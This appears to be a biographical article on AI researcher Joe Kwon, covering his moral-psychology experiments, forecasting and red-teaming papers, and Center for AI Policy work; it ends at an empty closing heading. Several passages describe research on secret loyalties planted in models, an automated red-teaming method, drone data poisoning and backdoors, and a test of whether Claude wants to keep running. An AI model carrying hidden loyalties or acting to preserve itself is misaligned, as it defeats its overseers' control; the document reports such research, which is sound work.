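# Joe Kwon: from research at MIT to AI policy

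## Who Joe Kwon is, and which records are his

Joe Kwon is an AI researcher who studied computer science and psychology, worked on machine learning and cognitive science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and later moved into AI policy. As of October 2026 he was on the research staff of Guidelight AI Standards, where he worked on standards for the safe development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and on ways to assess developers' practices. He also mentors at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with people already in the field. He and Alfie Lamerton of Formation Research share a stream there on secret loyalties, which are undisclosed dispositions that someone deliberately builds into an AI model to advance a particular actor's interests.

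Language models and alignment come up throughout Kwon's work. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Kwon's early interest in alignment drew heavily on psychology. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, he wrote that he wanted to understand how human values form and how AI systems could learn them robustly.

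### Posts and dates

Hardly any of Kwon's profiles carry dates, so much of the chronology has to come from signed work and programme calendars.

| Place | Degree or work | Dates the records support |
|---|---|---|
| Yale University | BS in computer science and psychology | Before MIT; year unknown |
| MIT | Machine learning safety and computational cognitive science | There at some point in or after December 2021 |
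| LG AI Research | Research engineer; multilingual language models | Before February 2025 |
| Center for AI Policy | Technical policy analyst | Listed work from 14 February to 20 March 2025 |
| GovAI | Seasonal fellow | Autumn 2025; planned dates 15 September to 5 December |
| Forethought | Threat modelling | Related publications from February to May 2026 |
| Guidelight AI Standards | Member of research staff | By October 2026 |

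His Yale degree appears on his staff page at the Center for AI Policy, a nonpartisan organisation that sought to reduce catastrophic risks from AI through policy work and advocacy. The profiles present MIT only as a place where he did research, and none of them lists an MIT degree.

Kwon's Future of Life Institute profile helps to date his time at MIT. It lists MIT as his organisation, and in it he wrote that he was excited about "ELK-related ideas". ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has represented internally. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, published the report that gave the problem its name, so Kwon probably wrote the profile then or later.

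Kwon's next job seems to have been at LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the South Korean company LG. He was a research engineer there and worked with large language models, which were multilingual according to the MATS biography. According to the Center's page, he held this job before he started in policy. The earliest piece on that page is dated 14 February 2025, so he had left engineering for policy by then. The date he started at LG is unknown.

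The dates for Kwon's time at GovAI, a research organisation that advises decision-makers on advanced AI, are firmer. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a paper on companies' in-house use of AI, Kwon and Casper (2026) state that Kwon did the work as a "Fall Fellow". Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also list him as a seasonal fellow in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The word "fall" suggests the Washington fellowship, since GovAI's earlier cohorts were summer and winter ones in the UK. GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* announced this new edition with a possible autumn session from 15 September to 5 December 2025. Its *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* confirms that the session took place, though Kwon may not have kept exactly to the advertised dates.

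The Center for AI Policy page is also out of date. A copy from 30 October 2025 still lists Kwon as a technical policy analyst, six weeks after the planned start of a fellowship that GovAI intended to be full-time and in person. His contributor page at Tech Policy Press also describes the Center job in the present tense. Neither page is good evidence of when he left. The dated work supports only that he was at the Center in February and March 2025.

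The MATS biography lists Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, after GovAI. Kwon published on secret loyalties between February and May 2026, and Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* credits the resulting paper to "Kwon et al." These are publication dates, so the Forethought job may have started earlier or ended later.

### How the records join

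Kwon is a common Korean surname, and several Joe or Joseph Kwons may work in computing. None of the profiles covers the whole career, so the evidence that they describe the same man comes from where they overlap.

The MATS biography lists MIT, LG AI Research, GovAI, Forethought and Guidelight, but not the Center for AI Policy. The Center's page lists Yale and LG AI Research and mentions research on "AI and cognitive science" without saying where. A short biography at Tech Policy Press lists the Center post together with AI and cognitive science research at MIT and research engineering in industry. It is very hard to believe that two different people combined AI with cognitive science, worked on language models at the same company and then went into AI policy. The missing Center post in the MATS biography is a little odd, but short biographies often leave out jobs.

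MATS connects the two forms of his first name by heading his profile "Joseph Kwon (Joe)". The Future of Life Institute's profile uses only "Joseph Kwon", but it matches the other records on MIT and on research subject, social and moral cognition, which is a fairly unusual interest among people working on AI safety. This is a good link, though a shared employer and job title would make it stronger.

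A user called joe k has a profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The user was a recent graduate "pivoting into alignment research", was doing research at MIT, and had belonged to Yale's effective altruism group. The profile is probably Kwon's, because these details match his path from Yale to MIT to AI safety. Little depends on this, since the Center's page already lists Yale and other profiles list MIT.

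The papers need a different kind of evidence, and the best comes from LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Kwon's account there runs from May 2020 to May 2026. A joint post with Owain Evans and "Dan H" in July 2022 announced a paper on forecasting world events with neural networks. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Joe Kwon, Owain Evans and Dan Hendrycks among the paper's ten authors. The same account published five posts on secret loyalties in February 2026, and in May a research agenda whose co-authors include Lamerton, his fellow mentor at MATS. Without a CV, this shared account is about the strongest evidence of this kind that the machine learning author of 2022 and the policy researcher of 2026 are the same person.

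The account's comments strengthen the link to MIT. Kwon mentions "cogsci projects" and describes his angle on alignment as working out what "human values" even are. In one exchange he asks whether craving chocolate and resolving not to eat it come from two separate value systems in the brain or from a single one that can plan further ahead. The Future of Life Institute profile mentions the same interest in where values come from. He also recalls discussing the differences between human and machine representations with Stephen Casper. The two later co-authored the 2026 paper about internal deployment and a 2023 paper about red teaming, which means searching for inputs that make an AI system behave badly so that the faults can be fixed.

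Some of dblp's attributions to Kwon are less certain than others. A 2024 paper on steering, which means changing a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs, shares no co-author with the forecasting or red-teaming papers. It does fit a question Kwon posted on LessWrong in May 2024, looking for group chats of people doing steering experiments. A 2025 paper on the persuasiveness of language models has forty authors, and Kwon's is the only name that also appears on the other papers listed there. Judging by co-authors and forum posts alone, it would be the least certain attribution. The list is also incomplete, and as of October 2025 it had nothing on moral judgment, a subject he worked on at MIT.

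The "MIT CSAIL" under the title of the internal deployment paper most likely refers to Casper's affiliation with MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, so it does not show that Kwon was back at MIT in January 2026. The footnote attached to Kwon's name lists GovAI, and of the two contact addresses, only Casper's is at MIT.

### AI Safety Camp and Lee Sharkey

Kwon is also reported to have taken part in AI Safety Camp and to have worked with Lee Sharkey, a researcher in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Both reports about these early years refer to the same project. AI Safety Camp is a volunteer programme in which new collaborators form teams and try out safety research. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes the six teams of a four-month virtual camp, and the last team listed is Lee Sharkey, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick.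 The title of the Alignment Forum copy adds "edition 5". Another team was still planning to present at a 2021 workshop, which dates the camp to that year. The slides *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, also name Kwon and list Sharkey as the presenter.

The team wanted to know what individual neurons respond to in a reinforcement learning agent, a system that learns by acting and collecting rewards. Feature visualisation is a standard method for finding this out in ordinary image networks. The researcher picks a neuron, calculates which small changes to the input image would raise its activity, makes those changes, and repeats until the image shows what activates the neuron most. This works only if every step between input and neuron is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in the step's input affects its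 output.

That chain breaks with an agent, because what the agent sees next depends on what it has just done. Cause and effect therefore run through the game as well as the network, and game code is not usually differentiable. To get around this, the team trained a neural network to imitate the game. They used a variational autoencoder, which compresses data into a compact code and learns to rebuild realistic examples from it. The part that rebuilds the examples contained both the game simulator and the agent under study. Because all of this was differentiable, the team could search the compact codes for a whole stretch of play in which a chosen neuron was as active as possible at a chosen moment. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about a very similar method, stresses that such a simulator stands in for the outside world, not for the agent's own mental picture of it.

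They tried this on an agent trained in CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels, and got sequences that raised or lowered the activity of the neurons for the agent's actions and its estimate of future reward. The neurons in its internal memory were harder to interpret because a single neuron would encode different features in different contexts, so the team turned to combinations of neurons instead. They called the results promising but early, and the generated images were still too coarse.

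The Joe Kwon on the team list is very likely the same person. The list gives no affiliations and none of his professional profiles mentions the camp, so the link depends on the name and on circumstances. In March 2021 Kwon asked on LessWrong about training a language model on another neural network. He later explained that he had in mind something that could put a chess engine's moves and goals into words, so that people could follow them. The team worked on a related question that same year. He also apologised for perhaps suggesting machine learning ideas too early and promised to study the subject diligently, which is roughly the stage at which people apply to such a camp. The list documents only this one team project with Sharkey.

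## Research on moral judgment, forecasting and language models, 2021 to 2024

Kwon came to moral psychology through alignment, hoping to clarify what human values are so that AI systems could learn them. On LessWrong, he proposed that people have two value systems. One was shaped by evolution, is mostly unconscious, and produces desires for things like sugar and status. The other is deliberate and contains "higher-order values", such as working hard for the good of society, though he admitted that he couldn't really specify these. He worried that recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online, exploit the unconscious system at the expense of the deliberate one. He also wondered whether powerful AI should take its goals from the deliberate system alone.

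Steven Byrnes, the alignment researcher whose posts had prompted some of these thoughts, disagreed. In a reply on the page *All of Joe Kwon's Comments + Replies*, he argued that a brain must eventually choose between the couch and the gym, so something must weigh all the considerations together. He said a single reward signal was the only solution he had heard that made sense to him. Kwon called his own idea "extremely crude" and wrote elsewhere that he was starting to lean away from it.

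None of Kwon's papers tests the theory. He kept a related doubt, that the goals people state are only part of what they value, so a language model can learn only so much from them. His experiments at MIT studied people's judgments of particular cases instead.

### When people accept cutting in line

The first of these papers, *Flexibility in Moral Cognition* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2022), examines how people know when it is all right to break a rule, using the rule against cutting in line. Kwon is the first author. His co-authors are Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, and Sydney Levine, a moral psychologist who led much of the wider research programme.

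The paper proposes that people understand what the rule is for. A queue treats everyone's claim as equal, so in an unusual case people can ask whether everyone could leave the line without things going badly. The paper calls this universalisation, an idea that goes back to Kant. Two simpler, competing accounts are that people apply the rule literally or that they add up the good and bad results of the action.

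To compare these accounts, the team made a video game in which eight characters line up to fetch water. Some maps have a single well with room for one character at a time, so the line is needed. Other maps have a long stream that everyone can reach at once, so waiting only slows down the characters at the back. After exclusions, 58 people watched 21 clips and judged whether a character's decision to leave the line was morally acceptable.

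When only that character left the line, participants accepted it in 28% of trials on maps that needed a line and in 89.1% on maps that didn't. No participant condemned every case, so they weren't applying the rule literally. The researchers also calculated the delay caused by those who left the line in each clip, but it could not explain the difference between the maps.

One result fits the theory less well. On maps that needed a line, acceptance rose from 28% to 57.3% when three or four characters left and to 72% when all eight did. But the map was the same, so the answer to "what if everyone did this?" should not have changed. The researchers suggested that breaking a norm may seem less serious when fewer people are following it.

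A second study addressed the possibility that participants feared one person leaving the line would lead others to follow. Its 60 participants learned that every other player had already locked in a choice, so this could not happen. The total time needed to collect the water was also equal in all four clips. People still accepted leaving the line less often where the line was needed (19.7%) than where it wasn't (72.1%).

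The third study used 13 maps, including six where it was unclear whether a line was needed, and each clip stopped before the outcome. One group of 47 people judged whether leaving was acceptable. Another 54 people rated how much better or worse off everyone would be if all the characters felt free to leave. The two groups' average answers correlated at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because different people answered the two questions, nobody could adjust one answer to suit the other. But 13 is a small number of maps, and both groups may have reacted to something simpler, such as how cramped the water looked.

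A follow-up replaced the second group's ratings with a simulation. Kwon, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, used 39 maps and had a computer send all eight characters straight for the water. Each character kept replanning the shortest path around the others, with a little randomness to prevent deadlocks. Kwon is the first of four authors here, and the new one is Tan Zhi-Xuan, also at MIT. Their measure of universalisability was:

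U = (total time if everyone queues − total time if everyone heads straight for the water) / time the last person needs if everyone queues

The team averaged this over five simulations per map. A positive score means the group as a whole would do better without the line. The team had 49 people judge acceptability and 50 judge universalisability, and excluded 17 of them for failing control questions.

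On one map, water-seekers enter a narrow path two at a time, and a character jumps the queue to slip in behind a pair. This lowers the total time and does little harm to anyone, but participants still judged it wrong. The simulation suggests this is because the whole group would fare badly if everyone did it.

Across all the maps, though, outcomes mattered a lot. A statistical model that combined universalisability with four measures of outcomes had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgments, which fell to 0.84 without universalisability. On its own, the actual change in total welfare had a correlation of 0.73 with the judgments, compared with 0.65 for universalisability. The 2022 paper had mainly argued against outcome-based explanations, but the follow-up gives them a much larger role. The model's exact weights are uncertain because the outcome measures overlap. For example,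 the weight on one measure of harm changes sign when the model omits total welfare.

### From a story to a predicted judgment

A researcher had to turn each scene into numbers before the queue models could predict anything. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, used a language model for this step. A neuro-symbolic model combines a neural network with explicit rules or variables that a person can read. Here the network was GPT-4, which extracted the morally relevant facts from a story, and a short formula turned those facts into a judgment. Kwon is again the first of three authors, and he was also first author of the workshop version by Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum (2023). The team presented that version at four workshops, according to Levine's *Publications* page.

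The stories came from MoralExceptQA, a benchmark that Jin, Levine and colleagues published in 2022. Its 148 scenarios cover cutting in line, damaging someone's property, and cannonballing into a pool at a summer camp that bans it. Many people judged each scenario, so researchers can test how well a model predicts both the share who found the action acceptable and the majority view.

One scenario is about a man called Hank. A stranger offers Hank $1,000 to break all the windows in his neighbour's house without the neighbour's permission, and Hank does it. The formula for property cases needs two numbers, the stranger's offer and the cost of undoing the damage. GPT-4 gets both from the story, estimating the repair cost itself. The probability p that a person finds the action acceptable is then:

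p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × cost)))

Here β sets how heavily the damage counts against the payment, and γ sets how sharply judgments change as the balance shifts. For illustration, suppose GPT-4 estimates the repairs at $4,000, with β = 1 and γ = 0.001. The offer minus the cost is −3,000. Multiplying by γ gives −3, so p is 1/(1 + e^3), or about 0.05. The model would predict that about one person in twenty accepts what Hank did. If the repairs cost only $200, p would be about 0.69.

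This formula comes from Levine's earlier work on "virtual bargaining", the idea that people judge a violation by imagining what everyone affected would have agreed to. For example, a neighbour might accept $200 of damage in return for a share of $1,000. The method is attractive because anyone who doubts a prediction can see which number to dispute.

Kwon and his co-authors tried three versions. In the one that relied most on GPT-4, they also used it to choose which features of a story mattered. The other two used features from earlier psychology studies. In the table, accuracy is how often a system's prediction matched the majority's judgment, and error is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of people who accepted the action.

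| System | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT with moral reasoning prompts (previous best) | 66.05% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 alone | 84.29% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 chooses and rates features; regression predicts | 83.33% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 rates psychologists' features; regression predicts | 84.13% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 rates psychologists' features; psychological model predicts* | 84.13% | 0.11 |
| People rate the features; psychological model predicts | 88.10% | 0.08 |

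*The pool scenarios had no psychological model, so this version used a regression for them.

The workshop abstract reported an 18-point gain in accuracy over the much older InstructGPT. GPT-4 alone is as accurate as any of the hybrids, so nearly all of the gain came from a better language model. The hybrids' advantage is in the last column, because GPT-4 alone usually picked the right side but its estimates of how many people were on that side were far off. But this comparison slightly favors the hybrids, since their regressions were fitted to human answers to these scenarios and GPT-4 alone was not.

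A second experiment is more favourable to the hybrid. In a fishing village, one person who switches to a more powerful hook does little damage, but the fish die out if too many people switch. GPT-4 alone predicted the majority's judgment only half the time, because it did not account for how many villagers wanted the new hook. When GPT-4 instead estimated the consequences and a universalisation formula converted the estimates into a judgment, every prediction matched the majority's judgment and the error fell from 0.44 to 0.13.

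Human estimates of the consequences reduced the error further, to 0.06. GPT-4's estimates matched the researchers' own figures exactly, but people rated the outcome lower as the number of fishers approached the point of collapse, before anything had gone wrong. The formula modeled human judgment, so it predicted less accurately with the correct figures than with people's estimates. This complicates Kwon's original aim, because a system that learns values from people's judgments may also have to learn how people misjudge facts, or find some way to separate those errors from their values.

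### Forecasting and unfamiliar images

During the same period, Kwon worked with Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models could predict events in the news. Kwon is the fourth of its ten authors, and Hendrycks is the last.

The group collected 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments, Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell, and called the dataset Autocast. Some questions are true or false, some are multiple choice, and others ask for a number or a date. Tournament questions were useful because experienced forecasters had written them carefully and the tournaments had recorded how the crowd's forecast changed from day to day.

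A model can answer an old forecasting question from memory if it has already read about the outcome, such as the result of the 2020 US election. The researchers therefore collected more than 200 gigabytes of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022 and ordered them by publication date, so that a model answering a question could search only articles from before the question closed. They also trained models on older questions and tested them on those that resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022. The models could then be compared fairly with the crowd, which had also made its forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

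The overall score was the percentage correct on true/false questions plus the percentage correct on multiple-choice questions, minus the average error on numerical questions, all divided by two. The best single model found the ten most relevant articles and read them alongside the question. It got 65.4% of true/false questions and 35.8% of multiple-choice questions right and had an average error of 19.9 on numerical questions, for an overall score of 40.6. Random guessing scored 18.8, and the human crowd scored 82.5. Access to the news helped, and larger models made better use of it.

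The models were also poorly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The largest model of the best-scoring type had a calibration error of 40%, compared with 8% for the crowd. Training on the crowd's daily forecasts as well as the final answers cut the model's error to 17%.

These results are for models from 2022, and the largest in the study had only 4.3 billion parameters. Zou and colleagues thought that better ways of finding relevant articles and using their contents could improve the forecasts.

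Kwon is also fifth of eight authors on the group's paper on recognising unfamiliar images, *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2022). A 2019 version does not appear to list him. The conference website spells his name "joseph kwon", in lower case, on this paper and on the moral judgment workshop paper, which is weak extra evidence that both are his.

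The paper is about how an image classifier should handle images of things it was not trained to recognise. A common method treats low confidence as a warning sign. This is unreliable with thousands of categories, because a classifier may split its confidence between two similar breeds of dog even though it recognises dogs well. The paper instead uses the highest raw score, before the scores are converted into probabilities that must add up to one, so a familiar dog can score highly for both breeds.

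They tested this on more than 700,000 photographs of species absent from the training categories. With one of the classifiers, the new method rated an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one 63.2% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the old method and 50% for chance. The new method is better, but still too unreliable for a self-driving car.

### Finding faults and changing behaviour

Kwon's next project with Stephen Casper looked for faults in language models. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) lists him third of five authors. Earlier automated red teaming usually began with a classifier that could already recognise bad output, but a developer who has one can use it to filter the output. This team started from a rough description of the fault and built the classifier along the way. To study false statements, they had contractors label 20,000 sentences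 from GPT-3 as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither, and released the result as CommonClaim. A classifier trained on CommonClaim marked 74% of GPT-3's responses to the red team's inputs as false, up from 30% in the original sample, and many of them resembled political misinformation. The 74% is the classifier's own count, and in validation it had caught only 44% of the statements that people called false. The "neither" label, for opinions and obscure claims, helped direct the search to false statements. When the team instead used an existing dataset with only true and false labels, the search mostly found toxic or violent text that made no factual claim. The search also failed to find false statements when ChatGPT supplied the labels instead of people.

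By 2024 Kwon was also working on steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activity. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) lists him second of five authors, with MIT as his affiliation. It compares two methods that each add a vector, or list of numbers, to the model's internal activity. Function vectors come from the few components that contribute most to a task, while in-context vectors come from the overall difference in activity between contrasting examples. Most of the tests used a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Function vectors did better on precise tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. In-context vectors did better at making text less toxic or more positive, though the results depended heavily on the examples, and too strong a vector made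 the text incoherent. Function vectors even pushed the model away from positive text. This may be partly because of where the researchers inserted them, since adding them at two middle layers raised performance on these broader tasks by up to 21.36%. Because the paper tests only two methods on a handful of tasks, it is better evidence that neither method works everywhere than that one general approach is better than the other.

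Kwon also ran a smaller experiment of his own on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and published the results on LessWrong on 13 April 2024 as "Claude wants to be conscious". Judging from the comments, he gave Claude prompts about various values, including consciousness, and measured the length of its answers. He seems to have thought that a model that valued being conscious might write more to keep running.

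Readers objected that the prompts might be producing the effect. Garrett Baker asked whether it would persist with much less persuasive wording. He also pointed out that Kwon could have tried many prompts and reported only the ones that worked, and asked for a procedure that would rule this out. Rafael Harth thought a better test would be whether Claude wrote very long answers without any mention of consciousness.

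Kwon accepted the point about wording and said that a follow-up could use several versions of each prompt, including a more neutral one about consciousness. He told Harth that answer length changed a lot depending on whether a prompt came before the question and how long it was, and that he had tried to control for this. That control addresses the length of the prompts but not what they suggested to Claude, so the experiment can't distinguish a wish to be conscious from compliance with a leading prompt. Kwon wrote that he didn't expect most people to find the results surprising.

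## At the Center for AI Policy, 2025

The Center for AI Policy, or CAIP, lobbied the US Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023, and by January 2025 it had a team of ten. As a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, it could campaign for particular laws and candidates, but its donors got no tax deduction. According to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, its first money came from private donors and the grant programme Lightspeed Grants. All of Kwon's known work there dates from the last few months before the Center ran out of money and stopped most of its activities in June 2025.

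The Center's main request to Congress was to pass the Responsible AI Act, a bill its staff had drafted. Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, described it in *Please Donate to CAIP* (2025). Private auditors would have to examine the most advanced general-purpose systems, and a small federal office would check the audits and could block a release if an audit wasn't good enough. The largest data centres would have to verify who their customers were and meet minimum security standards. The government would get emergency powers to act against an AI system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. Groups that suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue.

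The Center didn't ask for a pause on superintelligence research. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce one, but congressional staff tended to end meetings when the Center raised the idea. He also had little faith in voluntary standards, since a single company that refused to follow them could still build something dangerous. The Center supported smaller measures too, such as protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

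### Kwon's job

According to Green-Lowe, Kwon, as technical policy analyst, helped the Center set the thresholds in its model bill, which determine how advanced an AI system must be for the rules to apply. The bill is supposed to leave most AI alone, so the thresholds must be high enough to avoid burdening ordinary software companies but low enough that dangerous systems are still audited. Kwon also wrote articles and reports for the Center and attended at least one conference on its behalf.

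Green-Lowe said Kwon had spent four years after his degree researching interpretability and social cognition at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley. If so, Kwon probably graduated by early 2021. The Berkeley connection fits his papers with Dan Hendrycks, who was there at the time. Kwon is not known to have publicly explained why he moved from research into policy.

Kwon's staff page lists three pieces. The Center labelled two of them "Opinion" and the third, a comment to the Commerce Department, "Policy". The comment is an official position of the Center, so it can't show what Kwon would have asked for on his own. The two opinion pieces are better evidence of his views, although he was writing for his employer's website and sometimes used "we" for the Center.

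### A conference and a comment on drones

The first opinion piece, *IASEAI '25* (2025), came out on 14 February and reported on the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, held in Paris the week before. Most attendees already cared about AI safety, and Kwon mainly argued that they needed to talk to people who didn't want regulation. He cited the government summit that followed there, where the US and UK declined to sign the pledges and Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "strangle" AI.

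To win over sceptics, Kwon suggested that regulators could apply strict rules only to high-risk uses, or adjust the rules as the technology changed. He was firmer about voluntary commitments, which he said had "proven insufficient in the past", and he wanted enforceable measures instead. He gave no example of a broken commitment, but Green-Lowe later cited OpenAI's promise to use 20% of its computing power for safety research, which he said the company had not kept.

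The comment on drones answered *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls and some technology imports. The Bureau asked for views on drone technology supplied by companies that foreign adversaries control. The Center replied on 4 March with *Comment on Securing the ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), arguing that the existing rules paid too little attention to the AI inside drones. An adversary could poison the training data by slipping in corrupted examples so that the system learns the wrong behaviour, or plant a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of the drone or disrupt it later.

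The Center asked for three things:

- Suppliers should have to document where their training data came from, keep records of any AI model contributed by a third party, and authenticate software updates cryptographically.
- Operators should be able to override or switch off the AI quickly when a drone behaves strangely.
- Drones should have to pass stress tests against corrupted sensor data, fake GPS signals and other attacks before certification.

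The Center's case for these measures rests on how the attacks would work, and its summary cites no drone that an adversary had compromised this way. Only the first request deals specifically with the supply chain. An override switch and a stress test are useful whoever made the drone, so the Center was also using a notice about foreign suppliers to ask for general AI safety rules.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

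Kwon's third listed piece, *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* (2025), appeared on 20 March. It is about a measure from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what frontier AI systems can do. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds that point by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

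p = 1 / (1 + e^(β(log t − log h)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time a person would need, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

Kwon reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, he wrote, AI could within five years carry out software projects that take experts weeks or even months. His projection follows from the trend. The horizon was about an hour at the time, though he didn't say so, and roughly eight and a half doublings in five years would raise it to about 380 hours, or nine and a half 40-hour weeks. He noted that 140 skilled professionals had spent more than 1,500 hours on the tasks, as evidence that METR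 had measured human performance carefully.

He then argued that longer horizons bring greater risks. At four hours or more, a misaligned or stolen system could do damage while fixing security flaws or updating critical infrastructure. At twelve hours or more, he thought AI might plan and coordinate complex actions with little human oversight. Kwon set these thresholds himself and gave no evidence for them. The article ends with a general call for "proactive governance and robust safeguards" and doesn't mention a particular bill.

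The main objection to extrapolating from METR's trend is that its tasks have answers that are easy to check. AI companies can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is vague or takes months to show. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. Kwon mentioned that unclear goals and coordination could make real work more difficult for AI. He also limited his five-year projection to software, unlike the people described in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, who share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. His section on risks goes further than the data, though, because strategic planning is very different from a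 coding task with a clear answer.

There are problems even within software. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so a projection about months of work went far beyond anything it had tested. Succeeding half the time is also a low bar for a system that works unsupervised. In early 2026 the most advanced model could reach 80% success only on tasks of about an hour and ten minutes. Measurement was also getting harder. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks.

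METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The seven-month trend that Kwon used would have predicted only about seven hours by then. The tasks have changed, so the two numbers aren't perfectly comparable, but the gap is large enough that his projection for software now looks too slow. If the new pace continued, models would reach a working month, about 160 hours, in late summer 2027, well before his five years were up.

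The same update gives the objection some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so this may be more a lag than a fixed limit. But a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how well a model would choose a research direction or do the kind of strategic planning that worried Kwon.

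### The report on AI agents

Kwon's most detailed policy work at the Center was *AI Agents*, a report published on 22 May 2025. The Center's staff page leaves it out and the report's web page lists no author, but in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the Center's closing newsletter, Kraus credits Kwon with writing it. An AI agent is a system that can plan tasks and use tools, sometimes for hours or days, with little guidance. *AI Agents* warned that people could misuse agents for cyberattacks, that humans could gradually lose control as agents made more decisions, and that many workers could lose their jobs. On job losses, it cited a Goldman Sachs projection that AI could automate work equivalent to about 300 million full-time jobs worldwide.

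The report recommended that Congress require companies to register advanced agents in a federal system, called an "Autonomy Passport", before releasing them. Each entry would record what the agent could do, where it could operate, how the company had tested it and whom to contact in an emergency. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would be able to suspend an agent that caused problems. A qualified professional would have to approve any action that could endanger life, move large sums of money or alter critical infrastructure. Federal agencies would also report every year on lost jobs and wages.

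These proposals resemble the risk tiers Kwon suggested in February, although here they are the Center's recommendations. The threshold is again hard to set. The passport would cover agents that handle money, control devices or run code, and running code is so common that many harmless products might need to register.

Kraus also credits Kwon with an article in AI Policy Bulletin that urged AI companies to adopt shared, transparent ways of evaluating their systems. Kwon finished it in the Center's last normal week of work. His contributor page at Tech Policy Press has a biography but no articles.

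### A study of persuasion

Kwon's name also appeared on a May 2025 research paper, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, now titled *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists his affiliation as MIT, as his 2024 paper on steering did, so this is very probably the same Joe Kwon. He is eleventh of forty authors, so it is hard to tell from the paper what he contributed.

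The first experiment had 1,242 participants in the US. Some took an online quiz and earned money for correct answers, while chatting in real time with a persuader who argued for a particular answer, sometimes the right one and sometimes a wrong one. The persuader was either another participant, who could earn a bonus for being convincing, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Persuader's aim | Quiz takers who followed Claude | Quiz takers who followed a person |
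|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Both together | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about three times as large when it argued for a wrong answer as when it argued for the right one. People whom Claude steered towards the truth scored about 12 percentage points higher than those who took the quiz alone, and those it misled scored about 15 points lower. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers.

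It is easy to change someone's mind during a quiz, because people often have no strong opinion about the answer. The wider evidence is also less clear than the paper's original title suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither language models nor people were consistently more persuasive. Results depended heavily on the setting, and live conversations like the ones in this experiment were more persuasive than single messages.

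### Why the Center closed

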